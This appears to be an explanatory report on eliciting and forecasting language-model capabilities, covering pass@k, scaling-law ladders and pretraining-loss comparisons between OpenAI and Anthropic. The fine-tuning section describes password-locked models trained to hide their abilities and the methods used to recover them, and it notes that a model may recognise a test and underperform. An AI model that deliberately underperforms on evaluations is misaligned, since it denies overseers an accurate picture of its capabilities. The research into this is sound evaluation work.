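Growth at the token limit is measured in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. For example, if a model scores 60 percent at 5 million tokens and 62 percent at 10 million, its growth at the limit is 2/log₁₀(2), or about 6.6 points. The study treats growth below 1 point as weak. All six models tested on Terminal-Bench were still above 1 point at 10 million tokens, as were all ten models tested on a set of hacking exercises at 50 million, so their scores at those limits are best read as lower bounds.

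### Repeated attempts and pass@k

A model that usually fails at a task may still succeed occasionally, and a user can simply try again. The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model has a 1 percent chance of success per attempt, the probability that it fails 100 times in a row is 0.99^100, or about 0.366. Its pass@100, the probability that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds, is therefore about 63 percent.

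In practice nobody knows p. Evaluators make n attempts, count the c successes, and calculate how likely a random selection of k of those attempts is to contain at least one success. Oh and colleagues use this standard estimate:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. With 200 attempts and k = 100, the estimated chance of at least one success in k attempts is 0 if none of the 200 succeeds, 50 percent if one does, 75 percent if two do, and 88 percent if three do. A model with a true 1 percent chance of success per attempt could easily produce any of these results. The estimate on a single task is very noisy when successes are rare, so evaluators need many more attempts or an average over many tasks.

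An average success rate is not enough to calculate pass@k for a whole benchmark. If a model has a 1 percent chance of solving each task, its pass@100 is 63 percent. If it always solves one task in a hundred and never solves the rest, its average success rate is still 1 percent, but its pass@100 is only 1 percent. Post-training seems to move models towards the second pattern. In 128 attempts at each task on WebShop, a simulated online shop, the post-trained version of Google's gemma-4-31B solved 26 percent of tasks every time and never solved 44 percent, so its pass@128 is 56 percent. The version with only pretraining solved no task every time but never solved just 12.4 percent, so its pass@128 is about 88 percent.

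Whether a high pass@k counts as a capability depends on whether someone can recognise the successful attempt. A programmer can run tests, a mathematician can have a computer check a formal proof, and a hacker can see whether an attack got in. In these cases one success in a hundred may be enough, provided the failures take little time or money and do no harm. A hacker whose failed attempts alert the target may not get a hundred tries. With medical or legal advice, a layperson given a hundred different answers usually can't tell which is right, so a high pass@100 is a poor measure of how much the model would help.

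Guessing can also inflate the measure. Someone who picks at random among four options has a 94 percent chance of choosing the right answer at least once in ten independent tries. Even on harder tests, checking only the final answer can give credit for flawed reasoning that happened to reach the right result, so Oh and colleagues chose tasks where the intermediate steps matter too.

In McFadyen and colleagues' experiments on Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting answers raised the success rate by 25.2 points when the model was told whether each answer was correct, and by 9.3 points when it was not. Even the lower figure is generous, because the study counted an attempt as successful if any of its submissions was correct. When the researchers counted only the first or last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks, with the largest drop on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good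 answer with a worse one.

An evaluator can use a fixed token budget for one long attempt or several short ones. Splitting the budget across ten attempts raised the success rate on Humanity's Last Exam from 41.7 to 60.6 percent, but on FrontierMath only from 62.5 to 65.3 percent. Three of the newest models did worse on FrontierMath with a split budget. Short attempts help little when each one runs out of tokens before it makes much progress, so an evaluator should try both approaches.

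### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is the most demanding of these methods because it requires training examples or an automatic way to reward success, as well as access to train the model. It can reveal abilities that prompts miss, since a model may have learned something in pretraining that it rarely uses in ordinary answers. Developers and researchers also use fine-tuning for a different purpose, to predict abilities that current models don't yet show.

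To find out how well fine-tuning recovers an ability, researchers need a model whose hidden ability they already know. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built such models for *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They trained language models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Then they tried to recover the full performance without the password. A few high-quality demonstrations were often enough, and training on one kind of task could also unlock others. When the researchers could score answers but had no demonstrations, reinforcement learning often worked, though less dependably. This is encouraging, but the researchers had created the hidden abilities themselves, and an ability that arises in ordinary training might be harder to recover. Good demonstrations may also be unavailable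 when a model can do something better than any person.

A model that improves after fine-tuning on 50 examples probably had most of the ability already, whereas one that needs 50,000 may have learned it from them. This distinction may not matter much to a safety team if a determined user could do the same training. It matters more to a forecaster, who should report how much data and compute the fine-tuning took. The evaluator should also score the fine-tuned model on tasks unlike the training examples, to check that it did more than memorise them.

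Even with all these methods, a model may recognise a test or underperform on it, and its score will then be misleading.

### How much elicitation is enough

Developers often use capability tests to argue that a model is too weak to cause serious harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) gives Google DeepMind's version of this argument. The developer chooses tasks that represent a dangerous ability, sets a score at which misuse could become possible, and tests the model. If the model scores lower, the developer can argue that it needs no special safeguards.

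The argument holds only if outsiders will not get more out of the model than the testers did. Shah and colleagues call the simple form of this reasoning naive, because a bad actor may put in much more effort. When they test safeguards, they compensate by giving the testers advantages, such as full knowledge of how the safeguards work. Evaluators could do something similar in capability tests by allowing fine-tuning, expert help or a larger budget than a likely attacker could afford. They would still have to judge how large an advantage is enough. Shah and colleagues say that testers can measure how hard it is to get at a dangerous capability, but that relating this difficulty to the overall risk needs more research.

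An evaluator could stop when more effort no longer raises the score. The growth formula above applies this rule to token budgets, and an evaluator could also apply it to weeks of work on a scaffold. But a score can stop rising because of the method used to test the model. Before anyone changed the memory settings on ARC-AGI-3, more work on prompts might have seemed useless, and an evaluator could have concluded that the models were bad at games. McFadyen and colleagues likewise warn that another scaffold might raise their own flat curves.

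Evaluators can instead match the effort of the people they are worried about. Testing with a large budget shows what a well-funded group could achieve, and testing with a small one shows what almost anyone could. This is more practical, but evaluators have to guess the attacker's skill and money. People may also keep finding better methods for as long as the model is available, so developers who set safety thresholds need to leave a margin for later enhancements. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* reports that METR spent two to three weeks of engineering time tuning scaffolds for two models and still treats its time horizons as lower bounds.

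No amount of testing can prove that a better elicitation method doesn't exist, so it makes sense to report both a low figure, from a simple setup that stays the same for every model, and a high figure, from the best elicitation the evaluator can manage. For example, *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, a paper from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, based its low forecast for SWE-bench Verified on 17 models in a simple scaffold and its high forecast on the best publicly reported scores. For January 2026, the low forecast was 54 percent and the high one was 87 percent. The high forecast had models reaching 90 percent around March 2026, and the low one not until January 2028. Giving only one of these dates would have hidden a 22-month difference that came entirely from elicitation.

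Better elicitation may still raise scores substantially even when the gap between the figures is small. Apollo Research forecast scores of 55 and 66 percent on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark. It suggests that the gap was narrower because few people had yet tried to improve scores on that test. The high figures are also harder to extrapolate because their trend combines better models with better scaffolds, which may improve at different rates.

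Both figures should be reported with the elicitation used to get them. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that without this information, they describe only a test configuration. A useful record, again with invented figures, might read: "The model scored 41 percent with one attempt in our standard scaffold. It scored 63 percent with ten attempts, hidden tests to pick the successful one, and a scaffold that two engineers tuned for three weeks on a separate set of tasks."

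## Predicting a large model's scores from smaller training runs

A developer planning a large training run can first train several much smaller models with the same recipe, test them, and extrapolate. Small models' scores are often too low or too irregular to extrapolate directly, so the usual method first predicts the loss, which changes more smoothly. A loss curve predicts the large model's loss on the test's correct answers from its training compute, and an accuracy curve converts that loss into a score.

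### How to fit the two curves

The small models should share the planned model's architecture, training data and learning-rate schedule, which sets how much each batch of text changes the model throughout training. The developer also has to tune each model for its size, since a badly tuned model distorts the curve.

An evaluator then gives every model the test questions and records the probability it assigns to the text of each correct answer. The loss on a question is minus the logarithm of that probability, divided by the length of the answer so that long answers don't count more. The average over all questions is the task loss. The loss curve has the same shape as the scaling law for pretraining loss:

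task loss = E + A/C^k

C is training compute, E is the floor, and A and k are positive constants. If some models train on many more tokens per parameter than others, the forecaster should use the version with separate terms for model size and data, because a big model trained briefly can use the same compute as a small one trained for a long time.

The accuracy curve is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

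accuracy = g + (h − g) × sigmoid(s × (m − task loss)), where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z)

Here g is the score from guessing, h is the highest achievable score, m is the loss at which accuracy is halfway between g and h, and s is the steepness. The shape makes sense because very weak models guess and very strong ones approach h. Forecasters can fit this curve to checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training, so they usually have many more data points for it than for the loss curve.

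### A worked example

Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer wants to forecast how a model trained with 10^24 FLOP will perform on a test with four options per question. Three small models, trained with 10^20, 10^21 and 10^22 FLOP, have task losses of 1.10, 0.90 and 0.75, and the fitted floor is 0.30. Their losses above the floor are 0.80, 0.60 and 0.45, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss above the floor by 0.75. Two more tenfold increases reduce it to 0.45 × 0.75², or 0.253, so the predicted loss is about 0.55.

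Suppose the fitted accuracy curve is

accuracy = 0.25 + 0.75 × sigmoid(8 × (0.6 − task loss)).

| Compute (FLOP) | Task loss | Accuracy on the curve |
|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 1.10 | 26% |
| 10^21 | 0.90 | 31% |
| 10^22 | 0.75 | 42% |
| 10^24 (forecast) | 0.55 | 69% |

If the large model's true loss is 0.60, its accuracy will be 62.5 percent, so an error of 0.05 in the predicted loss puts the accuracy forecast off by about 7 points. Errors in the predicted loss affect the forecast most in this steep middle part of the curve.

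The floor is another source of error, because three losses can't determine it. With a floor of 0.20 or 0.40 instead of 0.30, the best-fitting loss curve still comes within 0.004 of all three measured losses, but the forecast becomes 72 or 66 percent, respectively. The accuracy curve is also uncertain, because no small model scored above 42 percent, so the upper half of the curve is an assumption.

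### Llama 3 and the model ladders

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta used this method for its Llama 3 models. The small models were trained with at most 10^22 FLOP, and the flagship with 3.8 × 10^25, 3,800 times as much as the largest small model. To fill in the upper part of the accuracy curve, Meta added its older Llama 2 models, which had used more compute than the small ones but different training data. The forecast for ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, was only slightly too low. That is impressive for such a large extrapolation, but it is only one result.

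Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, used the method to predict the scores of two OLMo 2 models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, on eight tests. Their "ladder" consisted of 16 smaller models in four sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, with each size trained for four different lengths of time. Training the whole ladder took less than 1 percent of the compute used to train the two target models combined. The targets used about 80 and 200 times as much compute as the largest ladder model.

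The evaluators took the option whose full text had the lowest loss as the model's answer. They avoided the more familiar format, in which a model picks a letter, because small models pick letters at random.

| Test | Subject | Questions | Error, 7B (points) | Error, 13B (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | exam questions in 57 subjects | 14,042 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| HellaSwag | how a scene continues | 10,042 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
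| PIQA | physical common sense | 1,838 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Social IQa | social situations | 1,954 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | general common sense | 1,221 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| OpenBookQA | elementary science | 500 | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| ARC-Easy | school science | 2,376 | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | harder school science | 1,172 | 10.4 | 11.1 |

The average error was 3.8 points for the smaller target and 4.2 for the larger. The method did worst on ARC-Challenge, the test on which Meta had reported success. There the loss curve predicted a loss 7 percent too high for the 7B model. Even when given the true loss, the accuracy curve predicted a score 7.6 percent below the true one. Both errors lowered the forecast, which was 17 percent below the true score.

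Bhagia and colleagues also tried replacing the task loss with the loss on ordinary web text. This reduced the error on ARC-Challenge to 0.9 and 2.5 points and lowered the average error over the eight tests. But errors rose on MMLU and HellaSwag, which have the most questions and so are least affected by chance. They still recommend the task loss, because the loss on ordinary text may not predict scores well on tests in other subjects. A forecaster can easily compute both forecasts, and a large difference between them suggests that they may be unreliable.

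The same ladder later predicted the scores of a 32-billion-parameter model trained with almost 600 times the compute of the ladder's largest model. Errors were higher overall, but stayed within 3 points on HellaSwag, PIQA and Social IQa.

### Why wrong answers make accuracy hard to predict

Accuracy on a multiple-choice test also depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers, which the task loss ignores. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (ICML 2025), Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues measured how closely results on individual questions follow compute, using five model families and twelve benchmarks. On ARC Challenge, the correlation between compute and the log-probability of the correct answer was above 0.75 for about 90 percent of questions. That share fell to about 40 percent when they divided the correct answer's probability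 by the total for all the options, which brings the wrong answers into the calculation. Scoring each answer as right or wrong weakened the correlation further.

These fluctuations don't cancel out over thousands of questions. When probability moves from one wrong option to another, accuracy changes only if one of those options was competing with the correct answer. The average probability on wrong answers is therefore a poor predictor of how many questions the model gets right.

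Even so, the ladder predicted MLMU to within a point using only data on the correct answers. A fitted accuracy curve reflects how the probabilities of right and wrong answers usually relate under one training recipe, and it keeps working as long as that relation holds in larger models. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the two probabilities tend to rise together, but for any given probability on the right answer, the probability on wrong ones varied by orders of magnitude.

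Bhagia and colleagues tested a task loss that accounts for the wrong answers as well as the correct one. When they predicted accuracy from the true value of this loss, the average error fell from 3.6 to 2.75 percent of the score. But the new loss was harder to use in a forecast because it varied so little. On PIQA, a loss of 0.69 corresponded to guessing and a loss of 0.65 to 83 percent accuracy. On MMLU, switching to the new loss raised the error of the complete forecast for the larger target model from 0.3 to 10.4 points. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest fitting a separate trend for every wrong answer to every question, though they don't know whether such trends would extrapolate.

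### How often scores follow the loss

Lourie, Hu and Cho found that only 18 of 46 tasks (39 percent) scaled smoothly, but they used a stricter standard than the two-step method does. They looked for scores that followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss on general text. A task whose score stays flat and then rises sharply counts as irregular in their study, although a sigmoid may describe it well once some models have begun to improve. The two-step method would therefore not fail on all of the other 61 percent, although the finding is sometimes read as applying to all forecasts of this kind.

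Their result about validation text, the text on which researchers measure the loss, is a more direct problem for anyone comparing training data. They compared models trained on two large text collections, C4 and RedPajama, using CoQA, a test of conversational questions. The RedPajama models scored higher than C4 models with the same loss on C4, but the C4 models scored higher when the loss was matched on code in 100 programming languages. This is probably because RedPajama contains more code, so its models can have a low loss on code without being any better at conversation. The reversal can't happen when all the models train on the same data, as in a ladder, but it can mislead a developer who uses small models to choose between datasets.

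The authors acknowledge that the data and models they reused from two earlier projects may share unnoticed biases. They also describe scaling laws as unreliable only under current practice, and expect that better ways of measuring and fitting may solve some of the problems. They compare the situation to the early days of neural networks, which were hard to train until researchers learned how. Researchers have since tried several improvements to measurement and fitting.

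### Fitting accuracy directly to compute

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, leave out the loss altogether. They first rescale accuracy so that guessing gives 0 and a perfect score gives 1, and then fit a formula much like the one OpenAI used for GPT-4's coding scores:

−log(rescaled accuracy) = A/C^k.

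In the worked example, the smallest model is excluded because Krajewski and colleagues omit scores less than 5 points above chance. The other two models have rescaled accuracies of 0.083 and 0.231. The negative logarithms of these accuracies are 2.49 and 1.46, so a tenfold increase in compute multiplies the negative logarithm by 0.59. Its extrapolated value at 10^24 FLOP is 0.51, which corresponds to an accuracy of 70 percent, only one point above the two-step forecast.

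Krajewski and colleagues trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and tested them on twelve benchmarks. They fitted curves to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP and predicted the scores of runs that used up to 6.7 times as much compute. The direct method was off by 1.5 points on average (2.0 in a second set of results), while two versions of the two-step method were off by 4.4 and 4.7. They attribute the larger errors to compounding, since the accuracy curve can magnify an error in the predicted loss. On ARC Challenge, a two-step curve fitted the smaller runs better than one of the direct curves did but extrapolated worse.

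Bhagia and colleagues found the opposite. Their one-step formula had an average error of more than 30 points, but they had to fit its seven constants to only 16 finished models. Krajewski and colleagues fitted only two constants, extrapolated over a much shorter distance, and kept the ratio of tokens to parameters fixed. So a simple direct fit seems a good choice for a short extrapolation with a fixed recipe. For extrapolations of a hundredfold or more, the two-step method has the better record so far.

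### Grouping questions by difficulty

Both methods fit one curve to a whole test, although a model may improve at very different rates on different questions. Suppose a model's chance of solving a question is e^−loss, and its loss is 0 on one question and 2 on another. It always solves the first and solves the second 14 percent of the time, for an average of 57 percent. But its average loss is 1, which suggests a success rate of e^−1, or 37 percent. The size of this gap depends on how widely the questions vary in difficulty, so a curve for the average loss may predict the average score badly.

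Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs*, a paper from ByteDance, deal with this by grouping similar questions. They have each small model answer every question many times, for example 100, and record its success rate. Questions whose success rates rise in a similar way as models grow go into the same group, with at least ten questions in each. The researchers fit a curve to each group:

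score = g + (1 − g) × e^(−a/C^b − c)

The constant c allows for a ceiling below 100 percent. The method discards groups of questions that hardly improve with compute or whose predicted ceiling is too low, and extrapolates the rest. Another fitted curve, calibrated with the results of an existing large model, converts the score on these predictable questions into a score on the full test.

In one paper, researchers used models of 122 million to 12 billion parameters to predict the scores of a 70-billion-parameter model trained with about 27 times as much compute as the largest of the smaller models. Over eight tests, the average error was 1.63 points and the largest was 2.38, according to the paper's detailed results (the abstract gives an average of 1.36). Predictions made by fitting accuracy directly were off by 3.10 points on average, and those made by way of the training loss were off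 by 5.29.

Much of this accuracy depends on the existing large model. Without it, the average error rose to 3.96 points and the largest to 8.80, which is worse than the direct fit. This is a drawback for a developer whose next model will be stronger than any it can already test. According to the paper, the method also needs many questions and is unsuited to multiple choice, where lucky guesses distort the success rates. The paper does not fully test the method on mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their parameters for each token, and its theory doesn't cover models that reason at length before answering.

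### Predicting one loss from another

When the training data change, the old loss curve no longer applies, and a new ladder is expensive. Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, found a way to translate the old curve:

new loss = K × (old loss − old floor)^p + new floor

The two losses can come from two models of the same size and training length, trained on different datasets. They can also come from one model, measured on its training data and on the answers to a test. The constants K and p are fitted to pairs of losses.

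The team trained 528 models on six datasets, some entirely code and others with little or no code. The largest training budget was 4.84 × 10^19 FLOP, and the curves still predicted losses well for 3.3-billion-parameter models trained with 20 times that compute. For a new dataset, combining as few as eight training runs with the old curve could give substantially better predictions than using those eight runs alone. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) found that the same kind of formula generally fits across different architectures, tokenizers and training settings.

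This can replace much of the work on the loss curve, but it predicts only the loss on correct answers. The forecaster still needs an accuracy curve to convert that loss into a score, and wrong answers make that curve hard to estimate.

### Learning to forecast from past training runs

*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) points out that most of these methods need a series of models or many existing scores. A team with a single run under way may have neither. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), Hu, Pan and colleagues trained a small neural network to forecast the rest of such a run. The network receives the accuracy scores so far, the compute used between them, and the probabilities the model assigns to 256,000 individual tokens of ordinary text. It predicts a range of later scores without assuming that they follow any particular curve.

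The researchers trained the network on 144 public training runs, covering models of 90 million to 1 billion parameters and 24 datasets. They tested it on new runs, including models of up to 12 billion parameters. Given the first 20 percent of a run, the network predicted the other 80 percent on 66 tasks with an average error of 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for sigmoid curves. Its 80 percent intervals contained 77.6 percent of the results, close to the target. It also picked the better of two runs 76.6 percent of the time, compared with 63.7 percent for the sigmoid curves.

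The sigmoid curves had the advantage of using the true future loss, but they didn't use the new run's early scores, which seem to matter most. A version of the network given only the scores achieved roughly 90 percent of the improvement.

The network also extrapolates only a short way, to at most five times the compute already spent on the same model. It can therefore help developers decide whether to continue a run, but it can't forecast a large model's scores before training starts. The paper tests it only on classification tasks, where a model chooses among given answers, and says that tasks requiring a written answer may behave differently.

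### Checks before trusting a fit

A forecaster can run most of these checks before the large run begins:

- Confirm that the small models really share the large model's recipe. With the same training data, Lourie, Cho and colleagues found that the link between loss and capabilities held even across random architectures, but Xu and colleagues found exceptions. At equal loss, smaller models could outscore larger ones on a Chinese exam benchmark, and models with a constant learning rate did better on GSM8K than models whose rate fell over time. Planned post-training also changes scores, and none of these curves include it.

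- Look at where the small models score. If nearly all are close to chance, an ordinary fit has little to work with: in one experiment by van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, such a fit missed a larger model's GSM8K score by 13 points. The models also need to cover a wide range of losses. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, seemed to have no trend in one group's data simply because the models' losses were too similar.

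- Measure the noise. Bhagia and colleagues calculated how much the task loss varied over the last ten checkpoints of their largest ladder model. Across ten tests, this variation had a correlation of 0.82 with the error of the accuracy curve, but one very noisy test, Winogrande, produces most of that figure. Without it, the correlation is about 0.3. Low noise is still a good sign, since the complete forecast for the 7B model was within 2 percent of the true score on all four of the least noisy tests. High noise is harder to interpret, because some noisy tests were predictable too.

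- Make the ladder large enough. With models that used only 0.1 percent of the 7B target's compute, the error on MMLU was about 12 percent of the score, compared with 1.3 percent for the full ladder. Extra compute generally helped more when it went into larger models than into longer training.

- Hide the largest small models, fit both curves to the others, and predict the hidden scores. Then give the accuracy curve the hidden models' true losses, which shows which curve is responsible for an error. A short test of this kind can't settle a long extrapolation. In the worked example, floors of 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40 predict losses of 0.744, 0.750 and 0.757 for the third model from the first two. All three are close to the measured 0.75, yet they lead to forecasts from 72 down to 66 percent at 10^24 FLOP.

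- Plot the curves and their errors, as Lourie, Hu and Cho advise, and look for a pattern in the misses. If a curve is too low for the smallest and largest models and too high for those in between, it has the wrong shape, and the error will probably grow with distance. It also helps to repeat the forecast with a different floor, with the loss on general text, and with a direct fit. If the answers range from 60 to 75 percent, the published interval should be at least that wide.

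## Judging successive models by their pretraining loss

Loss curves fitted to small models of increasing size can predict the loss of a large model trained with the same recipe. These curves stop applying as a developer changes the data, architecture and training methods over several years. But the developer can keep measuring loss on the same text, and so compare models that have little else in common. OpenAI published such a comparison in November 2026, covering 13 of its models since GPT-3.5, and Anthropic published its own in December. The two companies disagree about whether AI developers should use loss to decide when to slow down.

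### Keeping the measurement comparable

The developer first sets aside text that none of its models will train on. Private text is less likely than public text to end up in the training data by accident. OpenAI, for example, used a fixed set from its own codebase. The developer then measures each model's loss on the set-aside text after pretraining and before reinforcement learning.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) presents OpenAI's results as log-perplexity, which is another name for loss. Perplexity is e^loss, so a loss of 0.761 is a perplexity of 2.14. At that perplexity, the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.14 equally likely tokens.

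A change of tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, can make comparisons of loss per token misleading. Suppose an old model's tokenizer splits a 1,000-byte file into 250 tokens, and a new model's splits it into 200 longer ones. If the average loss per token is 1.00 for the old model and 1.20 for the new one, the new model's total loss is 240, compared with 250 for the old one, so it predicts the file better despite its higher loss per token. Dividing the total loss by the number of bytes instead of the number of tokens solves the problem.

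The comparison mainly predicts how strong a starting point the model will be for post-training. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool for this purpose in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a reply to Pachocki, who holds the equivalent post at OpenAI. Loss is also available before post-training begins, and it doesn't saturate as easily as a benchmark does. To forecast what the finished model can do from its loss, the developer has to look at what earlier models could do at similar losses and assume that post-training will add about as much as before.

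### OpenAI's losses since GPT-3.5

Pretraining loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and to 0.732 for an unreleased model of November 2026. These losses correspond to geometric mean probabilities of 37, 47 and 48 percent for the correct token. Pachocki links losses near 0.76 to new mathematical results and expects further transformative capabilities at about 0.68 to 0.70. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them.

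Most of the fall in loss is recent. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, although they came out almost three years apart. OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from post-training and the change to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

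*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) fitted two connected straight lines to the released models, leaving out the unreleased one. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, or 7.1 times as fast.

The forecast depends heavily on which line is used. Starting from GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, the loss would reach the range of 0.68 to 0.70 in five to six months at the recent rate, or in roughly three to four years at the older rate. The size of the acceleration is also uncertain. METR's range for it is about 4 to 10 times, as reported in the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). If the older rate is right, speeding it up by that much would give a wait of anywhere from three to eleven months.

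A straight line also doesn't account for the loss floor, which is unknown for OpenAI's codebase. If the floor is 0.40, a fall from 0.761 to 0.69 removes about 20 percent of the avoidable loss, but if it is 0.60, the same fall removes 44 percent and is probably much harder to achieve. Equal falls in loss may also not mean equal gains in ability. *General capability* compares loss to a person's reaction time, which is related to intelligence, but not linearly.

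### Has pretraining really accelerated?

The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of OpenAI's graph might be an artefact of the measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits it has little held-out data. The same post mentions a concern that the graph may not correct for the tokenizer OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o. If the new tokens are longer and the graph doesn't correct for them, GPT-4o and its successors would look worse relative to GPT-4 than they were. That would flatten the early part of the trend and exaggerate the contrast with 2026, but it couldn't cause the fall since February unless OpenAI changed the tokenizer again.

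Ord also objected to using code as the test text. Developers have emphasized code more in recent training, so the loss on code could fall faster than the loss on other text. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* suggests that this isn't a big problem. It measured the losses of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on separate mixtures of code, web text and miscellaneous data, all newer than the models' training data. The three losses correlated strongly. Losses on individual datasets sometimes correlated less well, so the result may not apply as well to OpenAI's codebase, which is a single source.

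Even if the acceleration is real, it may not last. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. It then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once in a model known as Spud, which appeared around March 2026. Later models could also use computing power that had become available in the meantime. On this account, the steep line shows OpenAI catching up, and the pace should slow once it has used up the backlog. A forecaster who thinks AI has sped up pretraining research itself would expect the steep line to continue.

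Anthropic's losses offer some support for the catching-up account. They fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, or about 0.018 a year. They then fell from 0.250 for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 to 0.225 for an unreleased model in November, or about 0.043 a year. That is 2.4 times as fast, or less if one counts only released models. If AI assistance were the main cause of OpenAI's sevenfold acceleration, one might expect Anthropic's acceleration to be closer to sevenfold. But these rates are calculated from the endpoints of a short series, so they can't show which account is right.

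*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) suggests plotting loss against training compute. If the new models lie on the old curve, OpenAI only used more compute, but if they lie below it, the data or methods improved.

### When models with equal loss are equally capable

*LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan and others, 2025) provides the main evidence that loss can stand in for capability. With some exceptions, models that are trained on the same data and have equal loss do about equally well on other tests, even if their sizes and architectures differ.

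A company's models over four years don't meet the equal-data condition. The correspondence also applies to models just after pretraining, so it leaves out what reinforcement learning, tools or longer thinking add later. Kaplan's first objection to a limit on loss is about reinforcement learning, and the figures that 机器之心 reports from Kaplan's article show how much it can matter. The capability index in the table is Anthropic's own.

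| Model | Loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Unreleased Claude, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
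| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased Claude, September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Unreleased Claude, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The two companies' losses are on different scales, so they are comparable only between models from the same company. The index scores aren't entirely comparable across companies either, because Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public one.

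GPT-4o and o3 differ by 0.002 in loss and by 22 points on the index. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower on the index. A forecaster who relied on loss alone in 2024 and 2025 would have missed most of the progress and ranked some models in the wrong order.

Pretraining loss predicts scores much better for Anthropic's models since June 2026. A straight line from Fable 5 to the November model comes within 3.5 points of the scores of all five models in between. There are still small reversals, such as the unreleased August model, which had a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but scored 1.6 points lower. The close fit doesn't prove that the lower loss produced the higher scores, because post-training also improved during those months.

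The relation between pretraining loss and capability scores also changed over time. According to 机器之心, METR noted that since early 2026, the rise in capability indices had sped up far less than the fall in OpenAI's loss. Before then, scores rose while the loss hardly moved. A conversion from loss to capability fitted to the earlier years would have given badly wrong forecasts for 2026.

### Progress at a fixed loss

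Ivanov tried to separate progress in pretraining from everything else. The study used 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Ivanov measured the loss of each model's pretrained version, corrected for differences between tokenizers, and fitted a linear formula:

capability score = a − b × loss + c × release date

The score is Epoch AI's capability index, and a, b and c are constants. The constant c is the number of points the score rises per year among models with the same loss. Ivanov estimates it at 6.9 (95 percent interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so progress at a fixed loss was 52 percent as fast (95 percent interval 35 to 75 percent).

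These points are not directly comparable to those in the table, because Anthropic adapted its index from Epoch AI's and added many internal benchmarks, as the reference page *Epoch AI* explains.

The formula fits well, explaining 90 percent of the variation in scores, but the sample has only 19 models, and more than one can come from the same company. Its date term includes anything that improved with time, such as better post-training, longer thinking, and more training aimed at the benchmarks themselves. Because all 19 are reasoning models, the estimate leaves out a jump like the one from GPT-4o to o1. A forecaster who expects another change of that size should allow for more progress at a fixed loss than Ivanov found.

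### Limiting models by their loss

Pachocki proposes that developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. They would promise not to train past a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet an agreed milestone. Such a limit would take effect before the reinforcement learning stage, where some of the risks arise, and might give warning of abilities that nobody has tested for.

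Kaplan argues that loss is now a much better indicator of a model's capability than training compute, because algorithms have improved so quickly. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, and a developer might be able to stay among the leaders without exceeding that in a single run.

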